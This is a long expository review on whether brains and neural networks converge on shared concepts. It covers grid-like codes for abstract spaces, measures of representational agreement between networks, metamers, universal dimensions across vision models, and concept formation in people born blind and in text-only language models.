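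Bao, Gjorgieva and colleagues found six-fold signals in the entorhinal and prefrontal cortex of people who navigated a plane defined only by smells. Other results are less clear. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* (2024) tested angles from several regions, and only two predicted the signal elsewhere. The paper describes its evidence for a grid-like code as incomplete. *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (2026) found a six-fold pattern in the prefrontal cortex, with an effect size of 0.78, but not in the entorhinal cortex, where the scanner's signal was weaker. The 2020 paper on vowels, which also lie roughly on a plane, found no hexagonal pattern.

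This variation makes each positive result weaker evidence, because a laboratory that checks several regions has several chances of a false positive. Researchers usually correct for the regions they report, but they can't correct for unpublished failed studies.

In April 2026, Kransberg, Bråthen and colleagues published *Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals in a passive navigation human fMRI study*, a large study with predictions registered in advance. They scanned 110 people who watched themselves move through a virtual room and found no reliable six-fold signal, even among participants under 40, although other groups' pilot data had been encouraging. A separate recent study with the same task had also failed to find the signal. The task may explain these results, because participants had no control over their movements, and passively carrying a rat about disrupts its grid cells.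 Still, the signal should be easiest to find in ordinary space. If the method can miss it there, a failure to find it for emotions or vowels is only weak evidence against reuse.

Even if a signal were perfectly reliable, people might not use it to reason. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* (2025), participants quickly applied what they had learned to a rotated version of a task. A six-fold signal in the parietal cortex also rotated, but more slowly than their behaviour changed. This delay is hard to explain if the signal enabled them to adapt. Similarly, the trained networks could navigate without their grid-like units.

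Recordings from single neurons avoid fMRI's main weakness, but they are rare because researchers can make them only in patients who need electrodes for medical reasons. In 2022, *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* still called for such recordings to confirm the fMRI results. *Neurons in the human entorhinal cortex map abstract emotion space*, a 2023 preprint, reports that while neurosurgical patients did a memory task with emotional material, some of their neurons fired in a grid-like pattern over a plane whose axes were how pleasant and how arousing the material was. Most of these neurons were in the entorhinal cortex, where the later fMRI study of emotion found nothing. This is the most direct evidence for reuse so far, but it needs to be replicated.

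Shpektor, Bakermans and colleagues recorded 92 neurons in the hippocampus and 75 in the entorhinal cortex of people with epilepsy (*A hierarchical coordinate system for sequence memory in human entorhinal cortex*, 2026). The patients saw the same four pictures in a different order on each trial. In the entorhinal cortex, 47% of neurons responded to a picture's place in the sequence, such as third, and only 16% responded to which picture it was. The first group represented order separately from the pictures, which is close to what reuse requires.

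Shpektor and colleagues say their study did not address whether the brain repurposes grid cells for sequences or uses different cells. They scanned two groups of volunteers who had learned long sequences of tones with four nested levels, and found that the entorhinal cortex represented the coarser levels further forward. Rodents' grid modules follow a corresponding gradient from large to small spacing. The eLife editors considered some of the evidence incomplete and warned that the researchers might be reading too much into the similarity with rodents.

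### Learning a family tree

Sequences and planes are both sets of relations, so the brain might reuse something more general than a lattice. Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) built this idea into an artificial neural network in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*. The network represents an item's place in a set of relations separately from what the item looks or sounds like, then stores the two together as a memory of a particular thing in a particular place. In the corresponding theory of the brain, one part of the entorhinal cortex represents objects, the part with the grid cells represents structure, and the hippocampus combines them.

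A family tree shows why the separation is useful. Suppose Ruth has two children, Sam and Tess. Sam has Una and Vic, and Tess has Will and Xena. Ruth's code is blank, and everyone else's code is their parent's code followed by 1 for the older child or 2 for the younger. Sam is therefore 1, Tess 2, Una 11, Vic 12, Will 21 and Xena 22.

Each relation is now a rule that works for everyone in the tree who has that relative. "Parent" deletes the last digit, and "sibling" swaps a final 1 for a 2 or a final 2 for a 1. Suppose a network has learned these rules from other families and is given only two facts about this one, that Sam's sister is Tess and that Tess's mother is Ruth. It applies "sibling" to Sam's code, 1, and gets Tess's code, 2. It then applies "parent" to 2 and gets the blank code, where it stores Ruth. To find Sam's mother, it deletes the digit from his code and gets the blank code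 again, so it can name Ruth without having been given that fact.

The real network works on the same principle, but it learns patterns of activity instead of written digits. According to *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, it infers unobserved relations in physical space, in social hierarchies and in chains of comparisons, such as when A outranks B and B outranks C, so A outranks C. Its units also come to resemble several types of cell in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, partly because Whittington and colleagues modelled the network on those regions.

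In navigation, a good code updates by one rule per step, wherever the animal is. The family tree similarly has one rule per relation, but no lattice could supply these rules, because the order of the relations matters. Going from Tess to her parent and then to that parent's older child leads to Sam, while going from Tess to her older child and then to that child's parent leads back to Tess. On a flat map, fixed steps lead to the same place in either order, as a metre north and a metre east do on a floor. So "parent" and "older child" can't both be fixed steps, however we place the family on the map.

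If this theory is right, the brain learns spatial relations and kinship by the same method, and that method produces the hexagonal lattice on a flat floor. Finding a lattice in two systems would then show that both had learned how steps on a plane combine. Whether either could also learn a family tree would depend on its learning method, and several methods can produce a lattice.

### Lattices from clustering

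Mok and Love (2019) propose in *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models* that the brain uses a general concept-learning system to learn physical space, rather than reusing navigation circuits to learn concepts. They treat physical space as an unusually simple thing for this system to learn.

Their model starts with a fixed number of clusters at random points. When a new item arrives, only the nearest cluster moves, a small part of the way towards it:

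*c* → *c* + *η*(*x* − *c*)

Here *c* is the cluster's position, *x* is the item and *η* is the learning rate. If there are clusters at 2 and 8 on a line and the learning rate is 0.1, an item at 3 moves the first cluster to 2.1 and leaves the second where it is. After many items, the clusters sit where the items are.

Animals are unevenly spread over their possible features. Flying animals, for example, tend to be small and have wings. If the model learns from birds and mammals, its clusters gather into two groups with a gap between them. A rat exploring a box, by contrast, visits the whole floor fairly evenly, so the clusters spread out and pack into a hexagonal arrangement, like tennis balls dropped into a box. In this account, place cells correspond to the clusters, and grid cells signal how well the current position matches the nearest one. The match is best at each cluster, so grid cell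 activity peaks on a hexagonal lattice.

Mok and Love found that 45.3% of their simulations in a square box and 38.6% in a circular one met the usual standard for a grid cell, compared with 45% and 38% of cells in animals. When they moved the model from a square box to a trapezoid, its average hexagonal score fell from 0.277 to 0.058, with the lowest scores at the narrow end, as in rats. However, clustering alone doesn't explain why the lattices in a module line up.

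The bird experiment can't distinguish this account from the reuse of a spatial code. Constantinescu and colleagues sampled every combination of neck and leg length, and Mok and Love's model also produces a lattice under those conditions. A better test would be to teach people about animals that form two tight groups, with nothing in between, and then ask them to imagine one changing. Mok and Love predict no regular six-fold signal in this case. If the brain instead uses the same spatial lattice for every two-dimensional space of concepts, the signal should still be there.

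Their account gives more reason to expect shared concepts than reuse does, since two learners with similar experience should form similar clusters whether or not they can navigate. But it also makes the lattice itself poor evidence for those concepts, because the most regular lattice appears where experience has no groups in it, and therefore no natural categories to find.

### One dimension, two or three

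The behaviour of grid cells on a straight track gives some idea of how flexible their code is. A single number can describe a rat's position on the track, and the simplest repeating code would fire at equal intervals, but real grid cells often fire at unequal ones. These intervals are consistent with a straight cut through a hexagonal lattice, as though the rat were walking in a straight line across a floor. The circuit seems to keep its two-dimensional pattern even when one dimension would be enough.

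In three dimensions, the grid cells of flying bats and climbing rats still have several separate firing fields, but the fields don't form a regular lattice throughout the space. Kim and Maguire (2019), in *Can we study 3D grid codes non-invasively in the human brain?*, point out that the world, whether physical or abstract, is often high-dimensional, while most research on grid cells has used a flat plane. They also found that the fMRI method could detect one type of three-dimensional lattice. A brain could therefore have some other three-dimensional code that a scan would miss.

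This makes the bird result hard to extend to ordinary concepts. Whether something is a promise depends on who spoke, what they said they would do, whether they meant it and whether the listener relied on it. None of these is obviously a length, and together they don't form a plane. A brain might handle such a concept by attending to two features at a time. It could then still use a lattice, but we would not know how it picks the two features.

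In the bird experiment, the researchers chose the two features, neck length and leg length, in advance. Suppose a participant thought about overall size (neck plus legs) and proportion (neck minus legs) instead. Plotted on those axes, the birds would keep the same arrangement, but turned by 45° and enlarged. A hexagonal lattice stays hexagonal when turned or enlarged, so the scanner would show six peaks either way. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, some features describe a system better than mixtures of them do, as speed and temperature do for a spinning gear, but a hexagonal lattice is equally compatible with both descriptions of the birds.

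The scale of the axes does affect the signal. If a person's brain gave leg length twice as much weight as the experimenters did, the six directions would no longer be 60° apart on the experimenters' plane. With the first at 0°, the next two would be at about 41° and 139°. A clean six-fold signal therefore suggests that participants weighted neck and leg length roughly as the experimenters did, but they had just spent hours learning from pictures in which the experimenters had set that scale.

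If brains reuse navigation circuits to organise concepts, they would share a way to encode relations. A person might arrange birds by neck and leg length, while another mind arranged them by the pitch of their song and how brightly they reflect ultraviolet light. Both could use a lattice and work out what lies in a direction they had never tried. Researchers who knew the code might find each mind's map easier to read, but they would still have to discover what its axes meant and whether either mind had a concept of "bird" at all.

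## How agreement between systems changes from early to late processing

If circuits and concepts converge because the same pressures act at every level, systems that agree in their early stages should also agree in their late ones. Artificial networks are good for testing this because researchers can record every unit in every layer and train the same network many times. But two networks can agree by one measure and disagree by another, so a fall in agreement means little until we know what the measure is sensitive to.

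### Three ways to measure agreement

Suppose networks A, B and C have two units each and receive the same four pictures: a cat by day, a cat by night, a lorry by day and a lorry by night. In A, the first unit has an activity of 10 for a cat and 0 for a lorry, and the second has 1 for daylight and 0 for darkness. B has the same two units at different strengths, 1 for a cat and 10 for daylight. C's first and second units are the sum and difference of A's units, each divided by √2.

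Unit matching pairs each unit in one network with a strongly correlated unit in the other. A and B match perfectly because correlation doesn't depend on scale. A and C match badly because both of C's units mostly follow the cat signal, so A's daylight unit has a correlation of only about 0.1 in magnitude with either of them.

A similarity matrix collects the distances between pictures within one network. A and C have identical matrices, for the same reason that the two lists of town coordinates gave the same distances. A and B have different matrices because A groups the pictures by object and B groups them by lighting. In A, the two cats are 1 apart, and a cat and a lorry in the same light are 10 apart. In B, these distances are swapped.

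A fitted linear map, which predicts one network's units from weighted sums of the other's, predicts perfectly in both comparisons. To get from A to B, it divides the first unit by 10 and multiplies the second by 10, so its perfect score doesn't show that the two networks group the pictures differently.

| Comparison | Unit matching | Distances between pictures | Fitted linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
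| A and B | Both units match | Correlation of −0.49 | Exact |
| A and C | One unit matches | Identical | Exact |

These measures are all valid, but they test different things. A fitted map tests whether one network's information is available in the other in a simple form, while distances also depend on which information dominates. A good fit is therefore not enough to show that two systems organise the world in the same way. Bosch and colleagues note that, with a flexible map from network to brain, networks with drastically different designs and training predict brain activity about equally well. Testing the map on new pictures guards against accidental fits, but it would not reveal the rescaling between A and B.

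### The same network from different starting points

The simplest test of late agreement is to train one design several times, changing only the random starting weights. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, did this with four copies of a network based on AlexNet, an influential image classifier. All four classified just under 59% of new photographs correctly. In the first layer, 17% of the units in one copy did not correlate above 0.5 with any unit in another copy. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

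Unit matching exaggerates some of this disagreement. If one copy uses six units to represent human faces and another uses five, one unit has no match even though both copies represent faces equally well. Li and colleagues therefore also fitted maps that predict each unit in one copy from a weighted sum of units in the other. In the first layer, about five units were usually enough. From the third layer on, the prediction error was at least two and a half times as large, even when the map could use every unit. They could not tell whether the later representations differed or the maps had trained badly.

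Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, avoided both problems by comparing distances. They trained ten copies of a nine-layer network to sort small photographs into ten categories, then showed each copy the same 1,000 test pictures. Their score, representational consistency, is the squared correlation between two copies' lists of 499,500 pairwise distances. The copies were very similar in the first layer, but the score fell to 0.44 by the last layer, and to 0.71 in a second design. Different random starting weights affected the score about as much as training the copies on entirely separate photographs of the same categories.

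Most of the disagreement between the copies was within categories. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activity for all the pictures in each category and compared only the distances between the ten averages, the last layer scored 0.88. Averages over random groups of pictures scored significantly lower, so averaging alone does not explain the figure. The copies placed cats in general at similar distances from dogs and lorries, but differed much more in the distances between individual cats.

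The training objective is a plausible reason. A classifier's accuracy doesn't depend on whether it places a tabby nearer to a ginger cat than to a Siamese, as long as it keeps all three apart from the dogs, so the starting weights can determine how it arranges the cats. If so, adding a constraint should make the copies more alike. Mehrer and colleagues added one by randomly switching off 60% of the units at each step of training, a technique called dropout, and the last-layer score rose from 0.44 to 0.65.

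Shared concepts are more plausible than the 0.44 suggests, because the category averages agree, and a category's average is much closer to a concept than any single picture is. But people chose the ten categories and gave them to every copy as labels. The averages may agree because of those labels, and the copies may disagree within categories because they had no labels there.

Agreement falls with depth but can rise again in later layers. In ten copies of AlexNet, consistency fell to its lowest point, 0.62, in the sixth layer and recovered to 0.84 in the layer before the output. Li and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with the worst matches in the fourth layer and somewhat better ones in the fifth. The labels may make the copies more similar again near the output. Consistency didn't recover in the nine-layer network, so this pattern isn't general.

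The choice of distance can matter as much as the choice of layer. The 0.44 comes from correlation distance, which compares the pattern of activity across units and ignores its overall strength. With straight-line distance, the same ten networks score 0.74 at the same layer. Mehrer and colleagues suspect that differences in overall strength dominate straight-line distance and mask finer disagreements. They may be right, but we can't say how much these networks agree without first deciding which differences matter.

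Consistency between the networks was high after the first pass through the training pictures, then fell as accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.91), so the networks grew less alike as they learned the task. This is awkward for the Platonic view, which holds that systems grow more alike as they become more capable. It doesn't refute that view, which is mainly about much larger models with many tasks, but it does show that getting better at a task isn't enough to make networks converge.

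### Different layouts of the same information

Low consistency could mean that two systems represent different content, or that they represent the same content in different formats. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Each pair of networks began with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence.

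In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their representations still differed by an average of 0.139, on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement, and they gave different answers for about 3% of the test images. In a longer run with five pairs, 50,000 updates on the shared examples did not remove the difference.

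Mutlu then froze the networks and trained new linear classifiers on their internal activity. With 500 labelled examples of each digit, the classifiers' scores on the two networks were within half a percentage point of each other. With only 50 examples of each, classifiers scored 0.58 points higher on the network trained in one order than on the other. The two networks seem to have had nearly the same content for telling digits apart, in slightly different formats. The format affected how easily a new classifier could use that content when examples were scarce. But ten digits are a very small part of what a network might represent, and larger networks could differ in ways this test would miss.

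### Inputs that produce identical activity

Average scores over ordinary photographs can also hide differences in what the systems ignore. A mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light because both stimulate the eye's colour receptors in the same way. Physically different inputs that produce the same response are called metamers.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for artificial networks. They recorded the activity that a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted random noise until it produced almost exactly the same activity at that stage. Every later stage then matched as well, so the network gave the altered noise the same label as the photograph. They then asked people which of 16 categories the new image belonged to.

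People could usually recognise metamers from early stages. For the latest stages of ten standard image networks, they did little better than guessing, which would be right about 6% of the time. Many of the late-stage images looked like noise. The result was similar for two speech-recognition networks, where people chose among 793 words. Those networks recognised late-stage metamers as well as the original recordings, but the metamers sounded like noise to people.

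Agreement falls with depth partly because of how the test works. Suppose one stage of a network keeps only the sum of two pixel values. It cannot distinguish 3 and 4 from 0 and 7, and no later stage can recover the difference. These losses accumulate, so late stages have more metamers than early ones. An early stage that has discarded almost nothing will pass the test whether or not it resembles anything in a brain. Surprisingly, the late stages discard most of what people need to recognise a picture.

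Networks trained without human labels failed in the same way, so labels don't explain the result. The tendency of image networks to rely on texture doesn't explain it either. Training on images designed to fool the network made its metamers easier to recognise, but those from late stages were still much harder to recognise than natural pictures.

Networks disagreed with one another as well as with people. Feather and colleagues could predict how well people would recognise one network's metamers from how well other networks recognised them. Each network seems to ignore its own set of differences, beyond those the task requires it to ignore. If all the networks had converged on the same late representation, an image that one of them could not distinguish from a photograph of a cat should have passed for a cat in the others too.

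The result also shows that a network can predict brain responses well and still differ greatly from the brain. Two of the networks ranked first and second at the time on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, but their metamers were still unrecognisable.

### What the shared dimensions contain

The best evidence for late convergence comes from much larger collections of networks. Chen and Bonner (2025) and Hosseini and colleagues (2024) found that diverse models share some of their internal structure, and that the shared part resembles the human visual cortex more closely than the rest does. Neither study established what the shared part represents, so it could be low-level features such as colours and edges.

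Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models on 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they calculated how similarly the next-to-last layer represented every pair of photographs, then broke the resulting table into 50 dimensions. Each dimension assigns every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might give high weights to animals and another to anything red. They then paired each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model and scored how closely each pair matched.

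Such a score needs correcting for chance, because otherwise broad dimensions would look more universal than narrow ones. The raw score is the squared cosine, which is 1 for two lists in the same proportions and 0 for two that never overlap. If two unrelated dimensions each apply equally to a random half of the photographs, their squared cosine will be about 0.25. If each applies to a random tenth, it will be about 0.01. Mahner and colleagues therefore shuffled the photographs in one model, measured how much agreement remained, and rescaled the scores so that this chance agreement counts as zero.

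Other measures have a similar problem. In many dimensions, random points are all nearly the same distance apart, so two very wide layers can look alike on some measures even if they have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić retested the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2026 with this in mind. Mahner and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the width and depth of models can inflate similarity scores, and that the agreement left without this inflation is mainly about local neighbourhoods, or which items lie closest to a given item. For example, models might agree that a cello is close to a violin without agreeing on how far either is from a teapot.

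After the correction, the scores for individual dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Two training runs of the analysis on the same model typically agree with a score of 0.84, so the most widely shared dimensions reached 64% of the practical maximum. Untrained networks scored close to zero.

For 1,059 of the dimensions, Mahner and colleagues asked people what the photographs with the highest weights had in common. People found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% involved a common object or idea, sometimes together with a common appearance. Shared dimensions were also easier to interpret at three earlier depths, and they became more conceptual as depth increased.

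This fits the results from networks that differed only in their starting weights. In the most widely shared tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation in weights was between kinds of object. In the least shared tenth, about 71% was between different photographs of the same kind. In both studies, systems agree more about categories than about individual examples. In the newer study, this holds across models with many different designs and training methods, including some that learned without labels.

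This supports the idea that pressures towards agreement reach the conceptual level. The shared dimensions are also better than the unshared ones at predicting the activity of neurons in a late visual area of macaques and which of three objects people will pick as the odd one out.

However, widely shared dimensions contribute no more to a model's overall pattern of similarities than unshared ones do. A model can therefore have a recognisable "animal" dimension and still organise most images differently from other models. Mahner and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their models were built for tasks people find useful, and that the photographs show everyday objects.

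### How much the task matters at each stage

If systems share late representations because they share tasks, changing the task should reduce their agreement more in late processing than in early processing. Cadena, Willeke and colleagues tested this in *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024). They used 23 networks with the same design, trained on the same pictures but each for a different task, such as finding edges, estimating depth or classifying objects. They used each network to predict the responses of single neurons from two macaques in V1 (the first visual area of the cortex) and V4 (an intermediate one).

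Networks trained on almost any task predicted V1 activity well. Those trained to label the parts of a scene, estimate depth or divide a flat image into regions did best, with nearly identical scores. Networks trained to classify scenes or objects predicted V4 activity best, while two trained to find edges or distinctive points in a flat image did no better than an untrained network. Cadena and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups and measured each group's improvement over an untrained network. The weakest group achieved at least 74% of the best group's improvement in V1, but 16% in V4.

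A network with V1-like features could therefore have learned nearly any of these tasks, so a match in early processing is poor evidence of a match in late processing. This pattern is also expected if shared pressures explain convergence, since the networks were trained on the same images but for different tasks. The V4 result calls for some caution because the best network explained only about an eighth of the variation that a model could in principle explain, compared with half in V1. Networks trained on tasks involving three-dimensional shape also came fairly close to the best ones.

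Of the models that Mahner and colleagues studied, 25 shared the same design and training pictures. Among these, the models trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise from images had the fewest. Differences between groups of tasks accounted for about 60% of the variation. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half the score of networks trained on many kinds of object.

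Mahner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no single choice of design, objective or data explains which dimensions are universal. Their evidence for this is uneven. They found no effect of model size across all 162 models, or of ImageNet accuracy across the 101 they could compare. But some of their comparisons of training objectives involved only nine or ten models, too few to rule out an important effect. In one of these, the difference between two families of methods was large but narrowly missed statistical significance.

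Even supporters of a single best representation give tasks a role. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues suggest that networks may resemble brains because both face similar tasks and data. They point out that evolution shaped human vision for tasks such as detecting and classifying things, which engineers also train networks to do.

### Why the best match can lie in the middle

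Agreement with brains can peak in the middle layers of a network. Language models learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, and they get closer to a prediction with each layer. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) compared the layers of six language models with brain recordings from people listening to English podcasts. The last layer always predicted the next word best, but the layer that best predicted brain activity was between 40% and 70% of the way through the model.

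They link this to a layer's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent values needed to describe how its activity varies. A point on a bent wire has three coordinates in a room, but the wire's intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along it is enough to locate the point. In language models, intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers, where earlier work had found the richest information about grammar and meaning. Across the layers of these models, intrinsic dimension had a correlation of 0.88 with how well a layer predicted brain scans. In speech models, the correlation was 0.40.

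A layer with more dimensions might predict almost anything better, because it gives the fitted map more features to combine. Cheng and colleagues partly address this concern. When they trained models further to predict brain activity, both the models' intrinsic dimension and the amount of information about meaning in their layers rose. This makes it more likely that meaning is part of what the models and brains share. It doesn't establish that they divide up meanings in the same way, because the fitted map can strengthen some features and suppress others.

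For concept convergence, the layer where agreement peaks is as interesting as the height of the peak. The middle layers serve the model's general understanding of a text, while the last layers serve to produce a probability for every possible next word, which a listener's brain doesn't need to do. Agreement seems to decline once the two systems' tasks diverge.

### What depth does to a concept

Depth by itself does not seem to weaken convergence, since agreement recovers before the output of AlexNet and peaks halfway through a language model. The mathematical account in *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) suggests that whether depth strengthens or weakens convergence depends on the task.

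They measure how consistently a network represents a concept across contexts. Suppose a network is shown red and blue circles and squares. One arrow runs from its average response to red circles to its average response to red squares, and a second arrow does the same for the blue shapes. The score for the concept of shape, *α*, is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. If they are parallel, *α* is 1, and a simple classifier trained to recognize shape from red examples will tend to work on blue ones. If they are at right angles, *α* is 0, and the classifier's training on red examples is useless for blue ones.

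The same score can describe the raw inputs (*α*ₓ) and the target outputs that the network learns to produce (*α*ᵧ). For a simplified network with *L* hidden layers and no non-linear steps, Yang and colleagues prove that the score in the last hidden layer ends up satisfying

arctanh *α* = [1/(*L* + 1)] arctanh *α*ₓ + [*L*/(*L* + 1)] arctanh *α*ᵧ

Arctanh only stretches the scale near 1 and −1. The rest of the formula is a weighted average of inputs and targets, and adding layers shifts the weight towards the targets. If the inputs score 0.2 and the targets 0.8, one hidden layer gives 0.57 and nine give 0.77. Swapping the two scores leaves the one-layer result at 0.57 but lowers the nine-layer result to 0.28.

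In this simplified case, then, representations in deeper layers reflect the structure of the input less and the structure of the task more. Two networks with similar early representations should become more alike in how they represent a concept if their targets treat it alike, and less alike if they don't. Realistic networks may not follow the formula exactly. With ReLU, a common non-linear step that replaces negative values with zero, the result depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. One prediction did hold in small image networks, where scores rose from layer to layer when the task rewarded a clean separation of shape and colour.

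Yang and colleagues also tested the prediction on existing recordings from macaques. They compared V4 with the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area, on two concepts: whether an object is natural and whether it has limbs. Both concepts had higher scores in the later area, and classifiers trained there in one context worked better in the other context. A monkey's late visual stages therefore seem to represent at least some abstract distinctions in a consistent format. But the researchers chose both distinctions, and a brain or network could represent a distinction that no person has ever drawn just as consistently. They also compared two areas of the monkey brain rather than two different minds.

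## Whether concepts depend on the circuits beneath them

If minds build their concepts out of low-level circuits, changing the circuits should change the concepts. Researchers can't test this by replacing the edge detectors in a person's brain, but they can check which concepts form in people blind from birth and in language models that learn only from text, with no eyes, nose or body.

### Object categories without sight

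The ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, is a late stage of the visual pathway. In sighted people, it has patches that respond most strongly to particular kinds of thing, such as faces, bodies, places or tools. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* (Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues, 2020) describes a theory that these patches develop from simple visual preferences that are present from the start. For example, one part of the region might begin with a preference for curved outlines near the centre of gaze. It would come to respond to faces because they are curved and people look straight at them. On this theory, the patches could not develop without vision, and the region might take on a quite different function.

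Van den Hurk and colleagues tested whether the map needs vision by scanning 14 people born blind and 20 sighted people while playing them sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects (*Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex*, 2017). The scene sounds came from forests and beaches, and the object sounds from a clock, washing machine and car, according to R&D World. The sighted participants also looked at pictures from the same four categories.

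The blind participants' ventral temporal cortex responded differently to each category. These responses were so similar to sighted people's that the researchers could use them to predict which category a sighted person was looking at. The findings also held for the participants who were born without eyes and so had never perceived light.

The sounds also produced distinguishable patterns in the primary visual cortex, where edge detection begins, but those patterns did not generalize from sounds to pictures. The two groups' responses therefore matched at a late stage of processing but not at the first, which is some evidence against the idea that late categories depend on early visual circuits. But the responses to sounds were weaker than those to pictures, and the study did not locate the face-related responses in any individual blind person's brain.

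Mattioni and colleagues used sounds and pictures from eight categories. For each of the 28 pairs of categories, they trained a classifier to tell from brain activity which of the two a person was perceiving. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Average accuracy in this region was 71% for sighted people looking at pictures and 57% for people blind from an early age who were listening to sounds.

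The researchers then treated these accuracies as distances, so that two categories were far apart if the classifier could easily separate them. The blind group's distances for sounds correlated at 0.34 with the sighted group's distances for pictures. When other sighted people listened to the same sounds, the correlation was only 0.10.

A correlation of 0.34 is compatible with large differences, and the clearest one concerned animals. When Mattioni and colleagues divided the sighted group's categories into two clusters, they got living things and non-living things. The same procedure in the blind group put humans in one cluster and everything else, including animals, in the other. In a follow-up, *Impact of blindness onset on the representation of sound categories*, they found that visual areas encode the human voice more strongly in blind people than in sighted people. A plausible reason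 is that blind people constantly hear other people's voices but may know most wild animals only from conversation.

Experience can also add categories to the map. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization*, a position paper, describes monkeys that developed patches for letters and numbers after intensive training early in life. The same training later in life did not produce these patches. Monkeys never encounter letters in the wild, so the patches cannot have evolved for letters.

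Blindness is an imperfect test of whether concepts depend on the circuits beneath them, because a blind person's visual cortex still has whatever wiring forms without sight. Neuroscience News' *Humans Use the Visual Part of Their Brain When Hearing Sounds* describes experiments with birdsong, speech and traffic noise. The results suggest that the early visual cortex develops its division between the centre and the edge of the view even in people who have never seen.

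Blind and sighted people also share genes that may guide each part of the ventral temporal cortex to connect to suitable regions elsewhere, such as those that process voices. Mattioni and colleagues think connections of this kind could support the map. If so, the two groups have similar maps largely because they inherited the same plan for these connections, and the similarity is little evidence about a mind with a different ancestry.

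### Birds, light and colour

Comparing responses to words comes closer to comparing concepts in the ordinary sense. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2024) scanned 21 people born blind and 22 sighted people, all wearing blindfolds. Participants heard pairs of words from the same category, such as "the seagull" and "the parrot", and rated how similar their meanings were.

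Part of the precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back, responded more to names of animals than to names of places in both blind and sighted participants. Verbs for light, such as "sparkle", also produced a distinctive pattern of activity in the left temporal lobe in both groups, although the blind participants had at most minimal perception of light. The brain can therefore distinguish these categories without sight, the sense that would seem most important for learning them.

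Blind and sighted people both have the concept of a bird, but sight affects which birds seem alike. The squared correlation between the two groups' similarity ratings was 0.37 for birds and 0.47 for mammals, compared with 0.87 for verbs about the mouth, such as "bite". Blind people also agreed less with one another about birds, with an average correlation of 0.19, against 0.44 among sighted people. Anyone who has watched a crow and a parrot can compare their shapes and the way they fly. Someone who knows them from their calls and from descriptions has less information for comparing them, and different people will have heard different descriptions.

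Sight also matters for fruit and vegetables. Hauptman and colleagues cite earlier research in which colour influenced sighted people's judgments of how similar these foods were, but not blind people's. The two groups made similar judgments about tools.

Blind people know a lot about how things look. Inverse describes an experiment in which 20 blind and 20 sighted adults ranked animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups mostly did equally well. Colour was harder, and Hauptman and colleagues note that blind people tend to disagree about what colour an animal is.

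The 17th-century philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be a texture. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested whether blind people's knowledge of colour is that shallow in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. The National Eye Institute (2021) reports that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. According to Emma Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, they also make much the same inferences as sighted people about the colours of new objects. They cannot have done this by remembering facts, because nobody had told them what colour those objects were.

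Blind people also relate colours to each other in some of the ways sighted people do. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Even young blind children understand that a person can look without seeing.

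These tests measure whether a person can use a colour concept to predict and explain things, not what it is like to see red. That ability is closer to what the natural abstraction hypothesis is about. Barratt considers it almost certain that blind people acquire their knowledge of colour through language. If so, a learner without colour receptors can acquire a useful concept of colour, provided it can learn from people who have them.

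### Language models and brains

A language model that learns only from text is an extreme version of this case. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models with brain scans of 17 people. Eleven of the models, including four versions of GPT-2, had learned only from text, and the other four had also learned from images.

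The participants had thought about 180 concepts, from "table" to "emotion". Each concept appeared in a sentence, in a cloud of related words and with a picture. For each small block of brain tissue, Ryskina and colleagues listed the average response to every concept in each of the three formats. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of lists and averaged the three results to get the block's consistency. A block scores highly if it responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three formats.

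The researchers next used weighted sums of each model's activity to predict the brain's responses. They divided the cortex into 360 areas, and the models made better predictions in areas with more consistent blocks. The correlation was 0.79 for sentences, 0.74 for word clouds and 0.17 for pictures.

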